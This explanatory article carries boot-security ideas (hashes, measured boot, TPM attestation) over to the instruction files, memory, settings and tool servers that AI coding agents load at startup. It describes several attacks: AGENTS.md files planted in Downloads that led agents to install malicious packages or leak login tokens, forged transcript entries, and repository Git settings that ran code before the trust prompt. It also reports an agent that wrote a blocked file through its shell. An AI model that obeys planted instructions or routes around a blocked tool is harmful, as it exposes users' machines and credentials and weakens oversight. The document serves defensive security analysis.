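# Verifying what an AI agent loads at startup: measured boot, signing and attestation applied to instructions, memory and configuration

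## How does a computer build a chain of trust when it boots?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so the model can use tools and act on a computer or an online service. Before it starts work, an agent loads instructions, settings and notes from earlier sessions that often haven't been checked. Computers have the same problem when they boot. The first programs run before any security software, and anyone who alters those programs can control everything that starts afterwards. Engineers addressed this with a chain of trust, in which each stage of the boot checks or records the next before handing over control.

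The harness is the software around an agent's model that assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools and stores the agent's state. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The startup context is the instructions, memory, tool descriptions and configuration that the harness loads or applies before the first task. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) sorts some of this material by how long it matters. A prompt steers what the agent does now, a skill steers how it does a class of tasks, and memory carries over between sessions. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) reports that agents typically load all of a user's own memory files automatically at launch.

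A monitor is a component outside the model that inspects or blocks what the agent reads, writes or does. It may look for prompt injection, which is text that someone places in material an agent reads and that the model then follows as an instruction. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, observes, however, that some defences validate a tool's description after the harness has loaded it, which does not settle whether the harness should have loaded it at all. The paper calls for earlier trust checks, and boot security is a well-developed example of how to do them.

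### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Its digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same data always gives the same digest, so someone who keeps the digest of an approved file can later detect a one-character change, however large the file is.

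A digest alone doesn't identify who produced a file, so engineers use a digital signature for that. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, and keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. To sign a file, the signer computes its digest and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly these bytes. The checker needs only one public key instead of a list of digests that grows with every update, but the check is looser because it accepts anything the key's holder ever signed, including old versions.

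The program that checks the bootloader might itself have been tampered with, so another program must check it, and so on back to the moment of power-on. Antivirus software cannot end this regress because, as Osborn and Challener (2013) write in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, "software cannot effectively verify itself." Malware that runs with the same privileges as the antivirus program can switch it off.

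The chain therefore starts from the root of trust, a component that people trust without any earlier check. If it is bad, nothing later in the chain can make up for it. On a PC, the root of trust is usually the first firmware code to run. Osborn and Challener want that code completely write-protected, so that nobody can replace it with code that records false measurements.

### From power-on to the kernel

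A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip on a computer's motherboard, though firmware and software versions also exist. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind it, wanted a part that would add a dollar or less to the cost of a PC, so the TPM only responds to commands and never inspects the machine on its own. During boot, it mainly stores records that the rest of the machine cannot rewrite.

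Those records sit in Platform Configuration Registers, each large enough for one digest. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only *extend* the register, and the TPM then replaces the old value by this rule:

new value = H(old value || digest of component)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. Measuring a component means computing its digest and recording it this way before the component runs.

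When the computer powers on, the root of trust hashes the next piece of firmware, extends a register with the digest and only then starts that firmware. The firmware does the same with the bootloader, the small program that finds and starts an operating system, and the bootloader does the same with the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can then continue the chain. Linux, for example, has a subsystem called the Integrity Measurement Architecture that measures files as programs access them. At each step the software also writes an entry in an ordinary log, giving the digest and some indication of what it belongs to. The log is needed to identify individual measurements because a register combines them, possibly thousands, into one number.

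Each stage must measure the next one. If the bootloader measured itself, an altered bootloader could record the digest of the genuine one. Because the firmware measures the bootloader before running it, the record already exists when any altered code starts. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334, Internet Engineering Task Force, January 2023) uses the same sequence of read-only firmware, bootloader and kernel as its example, and adds that the bootloader must not be able to alter what the firmware recorded about it.

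The record should cover settings as well as programs. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a December 2024 guide for routers, switches and firewalls by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, says that most registers come in pairs by convention. The even-numbered register holds measurements of code, and the odd-numbered one holds measurements of the configuration for that code. The odd-numbered registers are more relevant to an agent because its instructions are mostly text files.

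### A worked example with small numbers

Real digests are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash. It puts the register's old value in front of the new digest to make one four-digit number, divides that by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00, and the digests are 12 for the firmware, 47 for the bootloader and 65 for the kernel.

Extending the register with 12 gives 0012, which leaves 12. Extending it with 47 gives 1247, which leaves 83. Extending it with 65 gives 8365, which leaves 23. The approved boot ends at 23 every time. The table also shows two more boots, one with an altered bootloader whose digest is 30, and one in which all three components are genuine but the kernel comes before the bootloader.

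| Boot | After one component | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (12, 47, 65) | 12 | 83 | 23 |
| Altered bootloader (12, 30, 65) | 12 | 66 | 69 |
| Changed order (12, 65, 47) | 12 | 04 | 59 |

In the altered boot, the register ends at the wrong value even though the kernel is genuine, because each result feeds into the next calculation. For the same reason, the order of the measurements also affects the final value.

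When the altered bootloader starts, the register already holds 66, and no command sets it back to 83. The bootloader can hide the change only by extending the register again with a number that takes it from 66 to 83. With the toy hash, simple algebra shows that 79 works, since 6679 leaves a remainder of 83. The genuine kernel then brings the register to 23, just as in an unaltered boot. A real hash function has to make finding such a number impractical. For SHA-256, nobody has published a method that does meaningfully better than guessing, and there are 2^256 candidates.

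The altered bootloader can still falsify later measurements, for instance by recording the approved kernel's digest and then starting a different kernel. But the bootloader's own measurement stays in the calculation, so the final value stays wrong until the machine restarts. A restart clears the registers, and Fedorkow and colleagues say there must be no way to clear them without running the root of trust again. They also recommend TPM 2.0 over the older TPM 1.2, which uses only the hash function SHA-1. Researchers have shown that attackers can construct two different inputs with the same SHA-1 digest, and both would produce the same measurement.

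### Blocking, recording and reporting

In secure boot, the firmware checks the bootloader's signature and runs the bootloader only if the signature is accepted. Measured boot, the process in the worked example, doesn't stop any software from running. The computer with the altered bootloader starts as usual, but a register holds 69 instead of the expected 23.

Osborn and Challener nevertheless call measured boot "a much more comprehensive security measure" than the secure boot that Microsoft introduced with Windows 8. It is more comprehensive as a record, because it can cover every stage and its settings, and it identifies the exact version that ran, whereas a valid signature identifies only the key that made it. However, measured boot provides no protection until something depends on that record.

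A TPM can *seal* a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only when its registers hold particular values. Microsoft's BitLocker seals its disk-encryption key this way. If malware changes the bootloader, the register values will differ and the disk will stay locked.

The other way is remote attestation, a signed report of the measurements that lets a distant party judge what the machine has loaded. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes such a system for Azure, the company's cloud service. Each host machine must submit its boot record before it may handle customer data. A host that fails cannot communicate with the rest of the fleet until staff have investigated and repaired it. The record includes whether secure boot was on and the digests of the databases of accepted and revoked signatures, so Azure uses measured boot partly to confirm that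 secure boot was blocking the right things.

### An attestation, step by step

RFC 9334 names the parties. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* compares this evidence with reference values, which are the digests it expects for approved components. The *relying party* uses the verifier's result to decide whether to deal with the attester. For example, a bank's server may refuse to transact with a machine in an unknown state. The verifier and the relying party can be the same computer. The RFC is informational, not an Internet Standard, and it defines roles and messages but doesn't prescribe a protocol.

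Before the exchange, the verifier needs its reference values, which usually come in a signed list from the manufacturer. It then sends the attester a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The attester's TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves the TPM. This signed package is a *quote*, and the attester returns it with the log.

The verifier checks the signature using a certificate that ties the key to this particular machine. Without that certificate, a compromised machine could pass on a quote from a healthy one. The verifier also checks the nonce, because a quote saved from before the tampering would contain an old number. Then it recalculates the registers from the log. In the toy example, the altered machine's log contains 12, 30, 65. The extend rule turns those entries into 69, which matches the signed register, so the log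 is intact. The verifier then finds that 30 is not the digest of any approved bootloader. If the attacker edits the log to 12, 47, 65, the rule gives 23, which doesn't match the 69 that the TPM signed. The log doesn't need its own signature because the verifier can detect edits this way.

A single correct final value exists only if the same components load in the same order every time. Once an operating system is running many processes, the order varies, and the verifier has to check the log entry by entry. A more basic limit is that a TPM can certify which digests it received but cannot establish that they describe what really ran. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of an attestation system, therefore separates the measuring environment, which produces the entries, from the certifying environment, here the TPM, which certifies that it received them. Confidence in the entries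 has to come from the chain, in which the root of trust measures the firmware, the firmware measures the bootloader, and so on.

Large operators run this exchange routinely. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes how the service that assigns work in the company's data centres challenges a machine and compares the signed answers with a policy written for that machine. The machine gets jobs, credentials and user data only if the answers match the policy. A failed attestation is evidence that the machine differs from its policy, but someone still has to find the cause. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, not attackers, and it automatically halts a rollout when failures rise.

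These mechanisms are useful when one party takes the measurements and another needs to trust them; a single party can just compare values. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents that work across organisations. Just before the model runs, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with values recorded at setup. In the paper's simulation, the whole check happens inside one process. *ATI* argues that a signature would add nothing there, since no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. That is reasonable for the simulation, but an outsider would have to trust the operator's report of the result.

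### Changes after the check

A nonce shows that the TPM signed its quote recently, but the measurements in it may date from a boot months ago. The machine can also change right after the TPM signs, and Birkholz and colleagues accept that this race is always possible. A verifier can only set the maximum age of the evidence it will accept.

The interval between checking an item and using it is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose a program hashes a configuration file, finds the approved digest, and then opens the file again to read the settings. If someone swaps the file between the two reads, the program checks the approved version but uses another. The program can prevent this by reading the file once, then hashing and using that same copy. Longer gaps are harder to close. According to Keylime, the Linux file log can guarantee that the system measured a file when a program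 accessed it, but not the file's current state. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checking of running software from their guide.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, reduces the number of people who can exploit the gap. It is an area protected by the processor. The host machine cannot read or alter the code and data inside, so an administrator of the host, or malware on it, cannot rewrite them after the measurement. A TEE can also produce its own attestations. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) applies TEEs to agents with a system named Omega, which records its components in a virtual TPM as they load and continues booting only if they match the reference values.

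A TEE does not stop the code inside it from changing its own data after the measurement, as an agent does when it writes to memory. Keylime notes that many cloud providers' TEEs require trust in both the processor and another proprietary component, such as the provider's hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines).

### What a matching digest establishes

If the root of trust is sound, the chain has no gaps, the quote is fresh and each digest matches, the verifier can tell which bytes the machine loaded, but not whether it should have loaded them. For example, a bootloader with a security hole still has a stable digest, which will match its reference value at every boot until somebody withdraws that value. Birkholz and colleagues qualify their mention of systems in a good state with "for some value of 'good'". Fedorkow and colleagues leave it to the device's owner to determine whether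 a known and untampered package is the correct one for the application. Similarly, Google says that attestation of software is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software.

Likewise, if the person who approved an agent's instruction file missed a planted sentence, the approved digest covers that sentence too, and the check will pass every time the agent starts.

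## What does an agent load before its first task, and who can change it?

A PC's boot chain is short, and most of its components come from the company that made the machine or the operating system. A coding agent's startup context has more authors. The vendor and the user each write part of it. Contributors to a shared code repository can add to it, and so can the agent, which leaves notes for its later sessions. Before engineers can measure this material, they have to know what it consists of and who can write to each piece.

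### What the harness loads

The system prompt comes with the harness. In a commercial product the vendor writes it, and in a custom-built agent the operator does.

An *instruction file* is a text file of guidance that the harness looks for in the working folder and adds to the context. It typically explains how to run a project's tests and which tools to use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses CLAUDE.md. The more widespread AGENTS.md began as OpenAI's format for its agent Codex. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that Cursor, Warp, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and several others adopted it voluntarily. Griffiths already lists Claude Code among the adopters in July 2026, but *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates its adoption to September and says Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no CLAUDE.md. In either case, agents from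 several vendors can now load the same file.

*Settings* configure the harness, for example by specifying which actions need the user's approval. A *hook* is a command that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before each tool call. Developers can use hooks to inspect or block what the agent is about to do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A program called a tool server provides the tools. Each tool comes with an *MCP tool description*, which explains in ordinary language what the tool does and when to use it. The harness adds this description to the model's context. A *skill* is an installable package of instructions, and sometimes code, for one kind of task.

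The harness may also load memory notes, which the agent wrote in earlier sessions. If the user resumes an old session, the harness also reloads that session's saved transcript.

Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) reports 116 instruction and hook files in 43 repositories used by one scheduled agent and its companions.

### Which items the harness enforces

The harness applies a setting whatever the model does, but the model may or may not follow text in its context. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this difference matters using three criteria that the computer scientist James Anderson set in 1972 for access-control mechanisms. Such a mechanism should be impossible to bypass, the program it governs should not be able to alter it, and it should be simple enough for someone to show that it is correct. A rule in the system prompt fails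 all three because the model may disregard it, injected text in the same context can override it, and nobody can inspect a neural network and prove that it will obey.

Li and colleagues rate hooks much higher, as impossible to bypass or tamper with, though only partly verifiable. But a hook is only as tamper-proof as the file that defines it. Claude Code can load hooks from a settings file, and in the paper's own tests it wrote to its settings file when running in its most permissive mode.

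In the table below, "user" also covers the machine's administrator and any program running under the user's account, since all of them can usually write the same files. The agent often can too. The paper's title refers to ring 0, a processor's most privileged level, because the model's output runs with the user's full authority by default. Some products and modes limit that authority with sandboxes and approval prompts.

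| Item | Where it sits | Who can change it | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness or the vendor's servers | Vendor, or the operator of a custom agent | Text |
| Instruction file for one project | Project folder, usually inside the repository | User, repository contributors, agent; also websites if the folder is Downloads | Text |
| Instruction file for all projects | The user's own folder | User, agent | Text |
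| Settings | The user's own folder, in some products also the project folder | User, agent; repository contributors for the project's copy | Settings |
| Hook | A settings file | Anyone who can write that file | Settings; the harness runs the command |
| MCP tool server | An entry in a settings file | Anyone who can write that file | Settings; the harness starts or contacts the server |
| MCP tool description | The tool server, which sends it to the harness | The server's developer or operator | Text |
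| Skill | A package on the user's machine | Publisher, user | Text, plus any code in the package |
| Memory notes | Files in the project folder or the user's own folder | Agent, user | Text |
| Saved transcript | A session file on the user's machine | Harness, agent, user | Text, including messages in the user's name |

Hashing the user's disk would miss changes to a remote tool's description, because the server's operator can change it without altering any local file. Li and colleagues list a check for changed tool descriptions among the protections that agents still need.

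A project folder can also contain files that trigger actions without a model reading them. Google Cloud describes a malicious tasks file that attackers distributed inside a supposed coding challenge. When the user opens the folder, a code editor parses the file, and its tasks lead to more code being downloaded and run. Antivirus engines did not flag the file for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. If an editor or harness acts on such a file before asking whether the user trusts the folder, the attackers' code can run before the user has a chance to refuse.

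### One startup, in order

OpenClaw is an assistant agent that keeps running between conversations. Its startup context is unusually easy to see because it consists largely of named text files. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Each agent ran about 400 sessions.

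When a scheduled job triggers the agent, OpenClaw loads the files in its workspace folder. These include SOUL.md for its personality, AGENTS.md for its operating rules and MEMORY.md for its memory, as well as USER.md, TOOLS.md and IDENTITY.md. The model then receives a one-sentence prompt to check its "heartbeat" and take part in Moltbook. The heartbeat is another workspace file, HEARTBEAT.md, with the routine for reading and posting on the site. All of this happens before the agent does anything a Moltbook user could see.

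An agent also loads material from earlier runs. OpenClaw keeps one continuing session per agent and condenses the older content into a summary when the session fills up. No person wrote that summary, so no one has an approved copy to compare it with.

Wilson and colleagues also measured how much one of these files can affect an agent's behaviour. They gave four agents the same model and files as a control agent, except for SOUL.md, which they replaced. The agent told to speak rarely averaged 9.3 words per post or comment, and the one with an explanatory personality averaged 261.5. The control agent, with the default file, averaged 91.9. There was only one agent per personality, length is probably among the easier traits to steer, and the scheduled prompt reminded each of these agents to follow its SOUL.md. Even so, anyone who could edit that file could have changed the agent's behaviour substantially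 without touching the software or the model.

An agent can sometimes change what it loads. OpenClaw agents, for example, can edit their own SOUL.md if they have write permission. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier cases in which such edits led to a drifting personality and hostile behaviour, so they gave none of their agents permission to write to that file. Osborn and Challener wanted the same protection for a PC's first firmware.

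### Comparing agents with operating systems

Write-protecting one file is a small part of how an operating system protects itself. Li and colleagues took 116 protection mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard operating systems textbooks. They searched for a counterpart to each in AI agents' documentation and source code, and in the research literature on agents.

They judged that 11 mechanisms had carried over intact. Another 26 exist in a weaker form, where protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check the agent can bypass. A further 14 work so differently that the old reasoning about them no longer applies. The remaining 65 are missing, and most are protections, such as separate privilege levels and audit logs that a program cannot alter.

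The figure of 65 depends partly on judgement. Li and colleagues reached 84 of their verdicts by reasoning from documentation and design, and "missing" means that they found no counterpart. They tested 25 mechanisms on real products. The result matched their analysis in 16 cases, made the description more precise in seven, and changed the verdict from missing to degraded in two. They calculate that at least half of the 116 would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. That rate is only a rough guide because they didn't choose the 25 at random, but a fair number of verdicts could be wrong without changing the overall picture.

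The tests covered three command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three used the same OpenAI model, and each run took place in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to show what the harness permits regardless of what a real model would do.

In all three products, text that the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Text that it wrote to the user-level file appeared in every project. A memory file therefore works much like an autostart entry, the kind of operating-system setting that launches a program at every login, except that it loads an instruction instead of a program. Deleting the file does not remove every copy, because the harness has already recorded the text in the session transcript.

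All three agents could also write to their own settings files in their most permissive mode. Gemini CLI could also do so in a mode meant for approving file edits. Li and colleagues tested whether the files were writable, but not whether the harness then adopted the change.

A check on one tool does little to keep an agent out of its instruction files. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder. But in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file through its command shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Protecting an instruction file requires blocking every route to it, in practice with operating system permissions or a sandbox around the whole agent.

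Li and colleagues added a forged record to a saved transcript, in the transcript's own format, and then resumed the session. All three products loaded the forged record into the model's input as a user message, in eight of eight runs each. They ignored a record in the wrong format in six of six runs. The harness therefore checks a record's format but not where it came from.

Li and colleagues do not call this an exploit, since the forger needs write access to the user's files. They also found that a resumed session does not inherit the old session's permission mode. These facts limit what an outside attacker can do, but the agent itself often has the necessary access. In their most permissive modes, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts. If an agent followed a planted instruction once, it could leave a copy in its transcript, and after a resume the model would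 receive that copy as the user's own words.

According to Li and colleagues, agents install skills without signatures or a permission manifest, which lists what a package may do. They based this on documentation and did not test it. If they are right, a harness cannot tell whether somebody altered a skill after its named publisher released it.

### A file that gains authority from its location

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a real attempt to exploit the way agents find instruction files. A coding agent on a customer's machine tried to install a known malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code, following an instruction in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The company says its software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. Its report, *Markdown Is the New Executable* (2026), also advertises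 that software, which monitors AI agents.

The file was aimed at Codex. According to OpenAI's documentation, as cited by David in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026), Codex reads instruction files before doing any work, and looks in the current folder if it cannot find the root of a project. Markovic reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, and that it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. That trust covers the whole folder, including files that arrive later. This is reasonable for a project folder whose contents the user controls, but browsers save files to Downloads from any website.

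Forever Security built a web page that can save an AGENTS.md file to a visitor's Downloads folder without asking. David cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without a prompt, though they showed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval. The file has no effect until the user starts an agent in that folder, which people do to tidy up their downloads or work on a file they have just saved.

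In the company's tests, Codex carried out the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those tests used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file was 13 kilobytes of ordinary-looking engineering guidance. Its length and dull tone seem to have helped the attack succeed, since Markovic reports that Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

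The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code. It presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network setup, but the change redirected Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. This worked about half the time. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two success rates can't be used to rank the products precisely because the files asked for different things.

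Both attacks used text to change a setting. Codex changed a configuration file that applies to the whole computer, so later sessions would run the attacker's command in any folder, even after the user had deleted the original AGENTS.md. Cleaning up after an infection therefore has to include the settings. The Codex attack goes further than the tests by Li and colleagues, which showed only that an agent can write to such a file.

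It is less clear how many people are exposed. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, and that roughly a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. The first figure counts customers, so one employee who did this once might be enough to include a whole company. The report's opening summary also describes that figure differently, as half of the companies measured having employees who ran these assistants at all. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions from that folder on customers' machines. This shows that people do it, but we can't tell how common it is without the total number of sessions. Cornelißen notes that nobody has independently checked the company's numbers, and David tried to but could not.

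Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine, though the demonstration proves that a website could have put it there.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Each step does work as designed, but vendors could change the design. A harness could treat Downloads as untrusted, or ask for approval again when a new instruction file appears in a folder the user already approved. Until vendors make changes like these, David's advice is sensible. He recommends never starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder you don't control, and treating instruction files as code you are about to run.

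Attackers can also put an instruction file in a repository, so that a user who deliberately downloads the project also gets a file the agent will trust. According to Workloft, the software security company JFrog reported in late October 2026 that it had found 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files. Workloft gives no figure for how many agents read the files or followed them.

Files in a clean repository can change after a developer reviews them. NVIDIA describes a simulated attack in which its red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, created a malicious software library for an otherwise harmless project. Such a library can write or modify AGENTS.md during the build. A developer who had read every file in the repository beforehand would not have seen the version the agent used.

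## What happens when a loaded file takes effect before anything checks it?

A developer who opens an unfamiliar repository in a coding agent to check whether it is safe may run its code before the check begins. By the time the agent accepts its first question, the harness has read the project's files, applied the settings in them and started other programs. Since July 2025, security researchers have reported a series of cases in which one of these steps ran code from the repository, either before the user had agreed to anything or after the user had approved a request that did not mention running code.

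Coding agents do have a check at this point, called the trust prompt. When a user first starts the agent in a folder, the harness asks them whether they trust that folder. The prompt serves the same purpose as the signature check in secure boot, but it relies on weaker evidence, because a user can answer yes without reading any of the files.

### The startup sequence

A harness with its steps in the wrong order would start like this:

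1. It reads the project's files.
2. It applies the settings it finds there.
3. It starts the project's tool servers.
4. It shows the trust prompt.
5. It accepts the user's first prompt.

Here the trust prompt appears after steps 2 and 3 have finished, so it cannot prevent anything in them. Moving it before those steps solves that problem. But between the user's acceptance and the first prompt, the harness still acts on the project's files without asking again.

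The table places the main cases on this timeline. A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| When it took effect | Agent | What took effect |
|---|---|---|
| While the harness was reading the project | Claude Code, Hermes Agent and others | A command in the repository's Git settings |
| While it was applying settings | Claude Code | A permission mode that suppressed the trust prompt (CVE-2026-33068) |
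| While it was applying settings | Claude Code | A new address for requests that carried the user's key (CVE-2026-21852) |
| While the trust prompt was waiting for an answer | Claude Code | A tool server (CVE-2025-59536) |
| After the user accepted | Claude Code | A startup hook |
| After the user accepted | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI, Copilot CLI, Codex | A tool server |
| After the user accepted | Claude Code | A program in the repository that took Git's place |
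| On a build machine, with no prompt at all | Claude Code | A tool server |

### Settings that took effect too early

Claude Code can read a settings file from a project's repository, so that a team shares the same configuration. Anyone who can contribute to the repository can edit that file. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws they found by examining what an outsider could do with the file.

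In July 2025, researchers reported that a file loaded by Claude Code could define a hook that runs at startup. Their test hook opened the calculator as soon as they accepted the trust prompt. They had expected a second prompt, because Claude Code normally asks before running a shell command and the trust prompt had mentioned executing files "with your permission." The hook ran after the trust check, so the order was right, but the prompt had not made clear what the user was allowing. Anthropic treated the wording as the flaw and corrected it in version 1.0.87. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of the advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

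The new prompt warned that a project might start tool servers, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to start one without the user's consent. They found two settings that approve a project's tool servers in advance, which saves teams from setting them up by hand. A project could include these settings in its own file. When the researchers tried this, the calculator opened before they had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 22 September 2025, 19 days after the researchers reported it, by making tool servers wait for the user's answer regardless of the project's settings.

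The remaining flaw exposed a credential without running any code. The project's file could change the address where Claude Code sends its model requests, and Claude Code sent several of these requests before the user had answered the prompt. Each one carried the user's API key, which gives access to the user's Anthropic account. A malicious repository could therefore send the key to an attacker's server. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also open files that colleagues had stored in the same shared workspace. Anthropic's fix delays all these requests until the user accepts.

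The title of their post lists two CVE numbers for three flaws, so it is easy to mix up which number belongs to which flaw. The post's timeline lists CVE-2025-59536 for the tool servers, CVE-2026-21852 for the leaked key, and only a GitHub advisory for the hook. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) supports this, because it describes code that ran before the user accepted the prompt, whereas the hook ran afterwards.

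GitHub scored the tool-server flaw at 8.7, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists a score of 5.3 for the key leak and a fix in version 2.0.65. The 5.3 looks low for a flaw that could expose a whole team's files. The hook flaw's 8.8 comes from an older version of the scoring system, so it isn't directly comparable with either score.

A project could also prevent the trust prompt from appearing. Claude Code read the permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt, and one mode suppressed it. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) rates this flaw, CVE-2026-33068, at 7.7. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* describes a later flaw, fixed in version 2.1.84, that let a malicious repository pass as a folder the user had already trusted if the attacker knew or guessed that folder's location. In both cases, the project's unchecked files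 could influence the result of the check, which is the same defect a bootloader would have if it measured itself.

### Commands that ran while the agent was looking around

An agent needs to know which files in a project have changed, so the harness runs Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Git has a performance setting whose value is a command for finding changed files, and it accepts that setting from the repository itself. When the harness checks the project's status, Git runs the repository's command, even though the check appears only to read files.

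Claude Code called Git before the user had answered the trust prompt, according to Nizry in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, a report for the software company Sonar. Anthropic removed that call in version 2.0.34, but Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still made five other Git calls before the user answered. One of them read the project's history, and a repository could make Git check the signatures in that history with a program the repository supplied, which let an attacker run code.

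Nizry says Anthropic had fixed these flaws by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. The fix for the leaked key was probably available before 28 December, the date Check Point gives, because it came in a lower-numbered version, 2.0.65.

GitLab lists a flaw in which a project's code could run before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Claude Code checked the version number of Yarn, a package manager, and this check could cause Yarn to load plugins from the project.

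Microsoft dealt with the Git problem in its editor VS Code in 2021 by blocking all Git operations until the user trusts the folder, according to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026). Several makers of coding agents still repeated the mistake. In September 2026, the security company Manifold Security published eight such flaws in seven agents, under the name GitSpawn. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the repository's command ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the command ran before the user had logged in to Qwen Code, and at the first keystroke in Grok Build.

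The Hacker News reported in *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) that four of the eight flaws were still open at publication. OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.131.0. Git does not copy these settings during an ordinary clone, so the attacker has to deliver the whole folder, for example as a zip file.

One of the open flaws was in Claude Code's cloud review feature. Nizry says Anthropic's patches moved risky steps behind the trust prompt, but paddo says Anthropic instead removed known dangerous settings each time Claude Code called Git. That approach fails whenever a developer adds a new call without the protection or an attacker finds a dangerous setting that Anthropic doesn't remove. The later reports fit paddo's account better, at least for some calls. Manifold reported the original setting again in June 2026, and then found that cloud review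 was vulnerable through a different setting.

Anthropic's release notes (2026) show that in October the company changed both ways of starting a cloud review so that each checks trust before running Git. If there is no terminal on which to ask the user, the command-line version does not run unless someone has explicitly overridden the check.

Cursor ran a repository's setup command before asking the user whether to trust the repository, in a feature that gives the agent a separate copy of the project to work in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt on 23 July 2026, three days after Manifold reported the flaw. Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so people on older versions had little reason to update. Manifold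 says the command still runs outside the sandbox, even when the user has turned the sandbox on.

### Tool servers that start once the user accepts

Asking the user to trust a project before loading its files still leaves open what the user's acceptance covers. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by Utevsky for the security company Adversa AI, compared four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four can start tool servers that the project defines as soon as the user accepts the trust prompt, and all four preselect the accepting answer, so the user only has to press Enter.

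A local tool server is an ordinary program. In these cases it runs with the user's full privileges, so it can read any passwords and source code the user can. It starts before the model produces any output, so a monitor that inspects only the model's tool calls would miss it.

The trust prompts differ in how much they disclose. Gemini CLI lists the project's tool servers by name. Cursor CLI warns about tool servers without listing them, and the other two don't mention them. Claude Code used to warn about them and let the user trust the folder with them disabled, but version 2.1 replaced that prompt with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project.

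The prompt never appears on automated build machines, which test proposed changes to a project, because they have no terminal to show it on. Anthropic's official add-on for GitHub's build service also enables the project's tool servers automatically. An outsider can propose a change that contains a tool-server definition, and the server will start if the build machine runs Claude Code on that change. In Utevsky's demonstration on a test repository, a planted secret reached Adversa's collection address seconds after the build started. How much a real attacker could steal depends on the credentials the operator gives the machine. Utevsky advises running Claude Code only on reviewed changes and keeping production credentials off the machines that run it.

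### What does accepting the prompt authorise?

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks that the product should prevent. It holds that the trust prompt is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and that a user who accepts the prompt consents to everything in that configuration. By that standard, CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because the tool server started before the user accepted, but a server that starts afterwards is working as designed.

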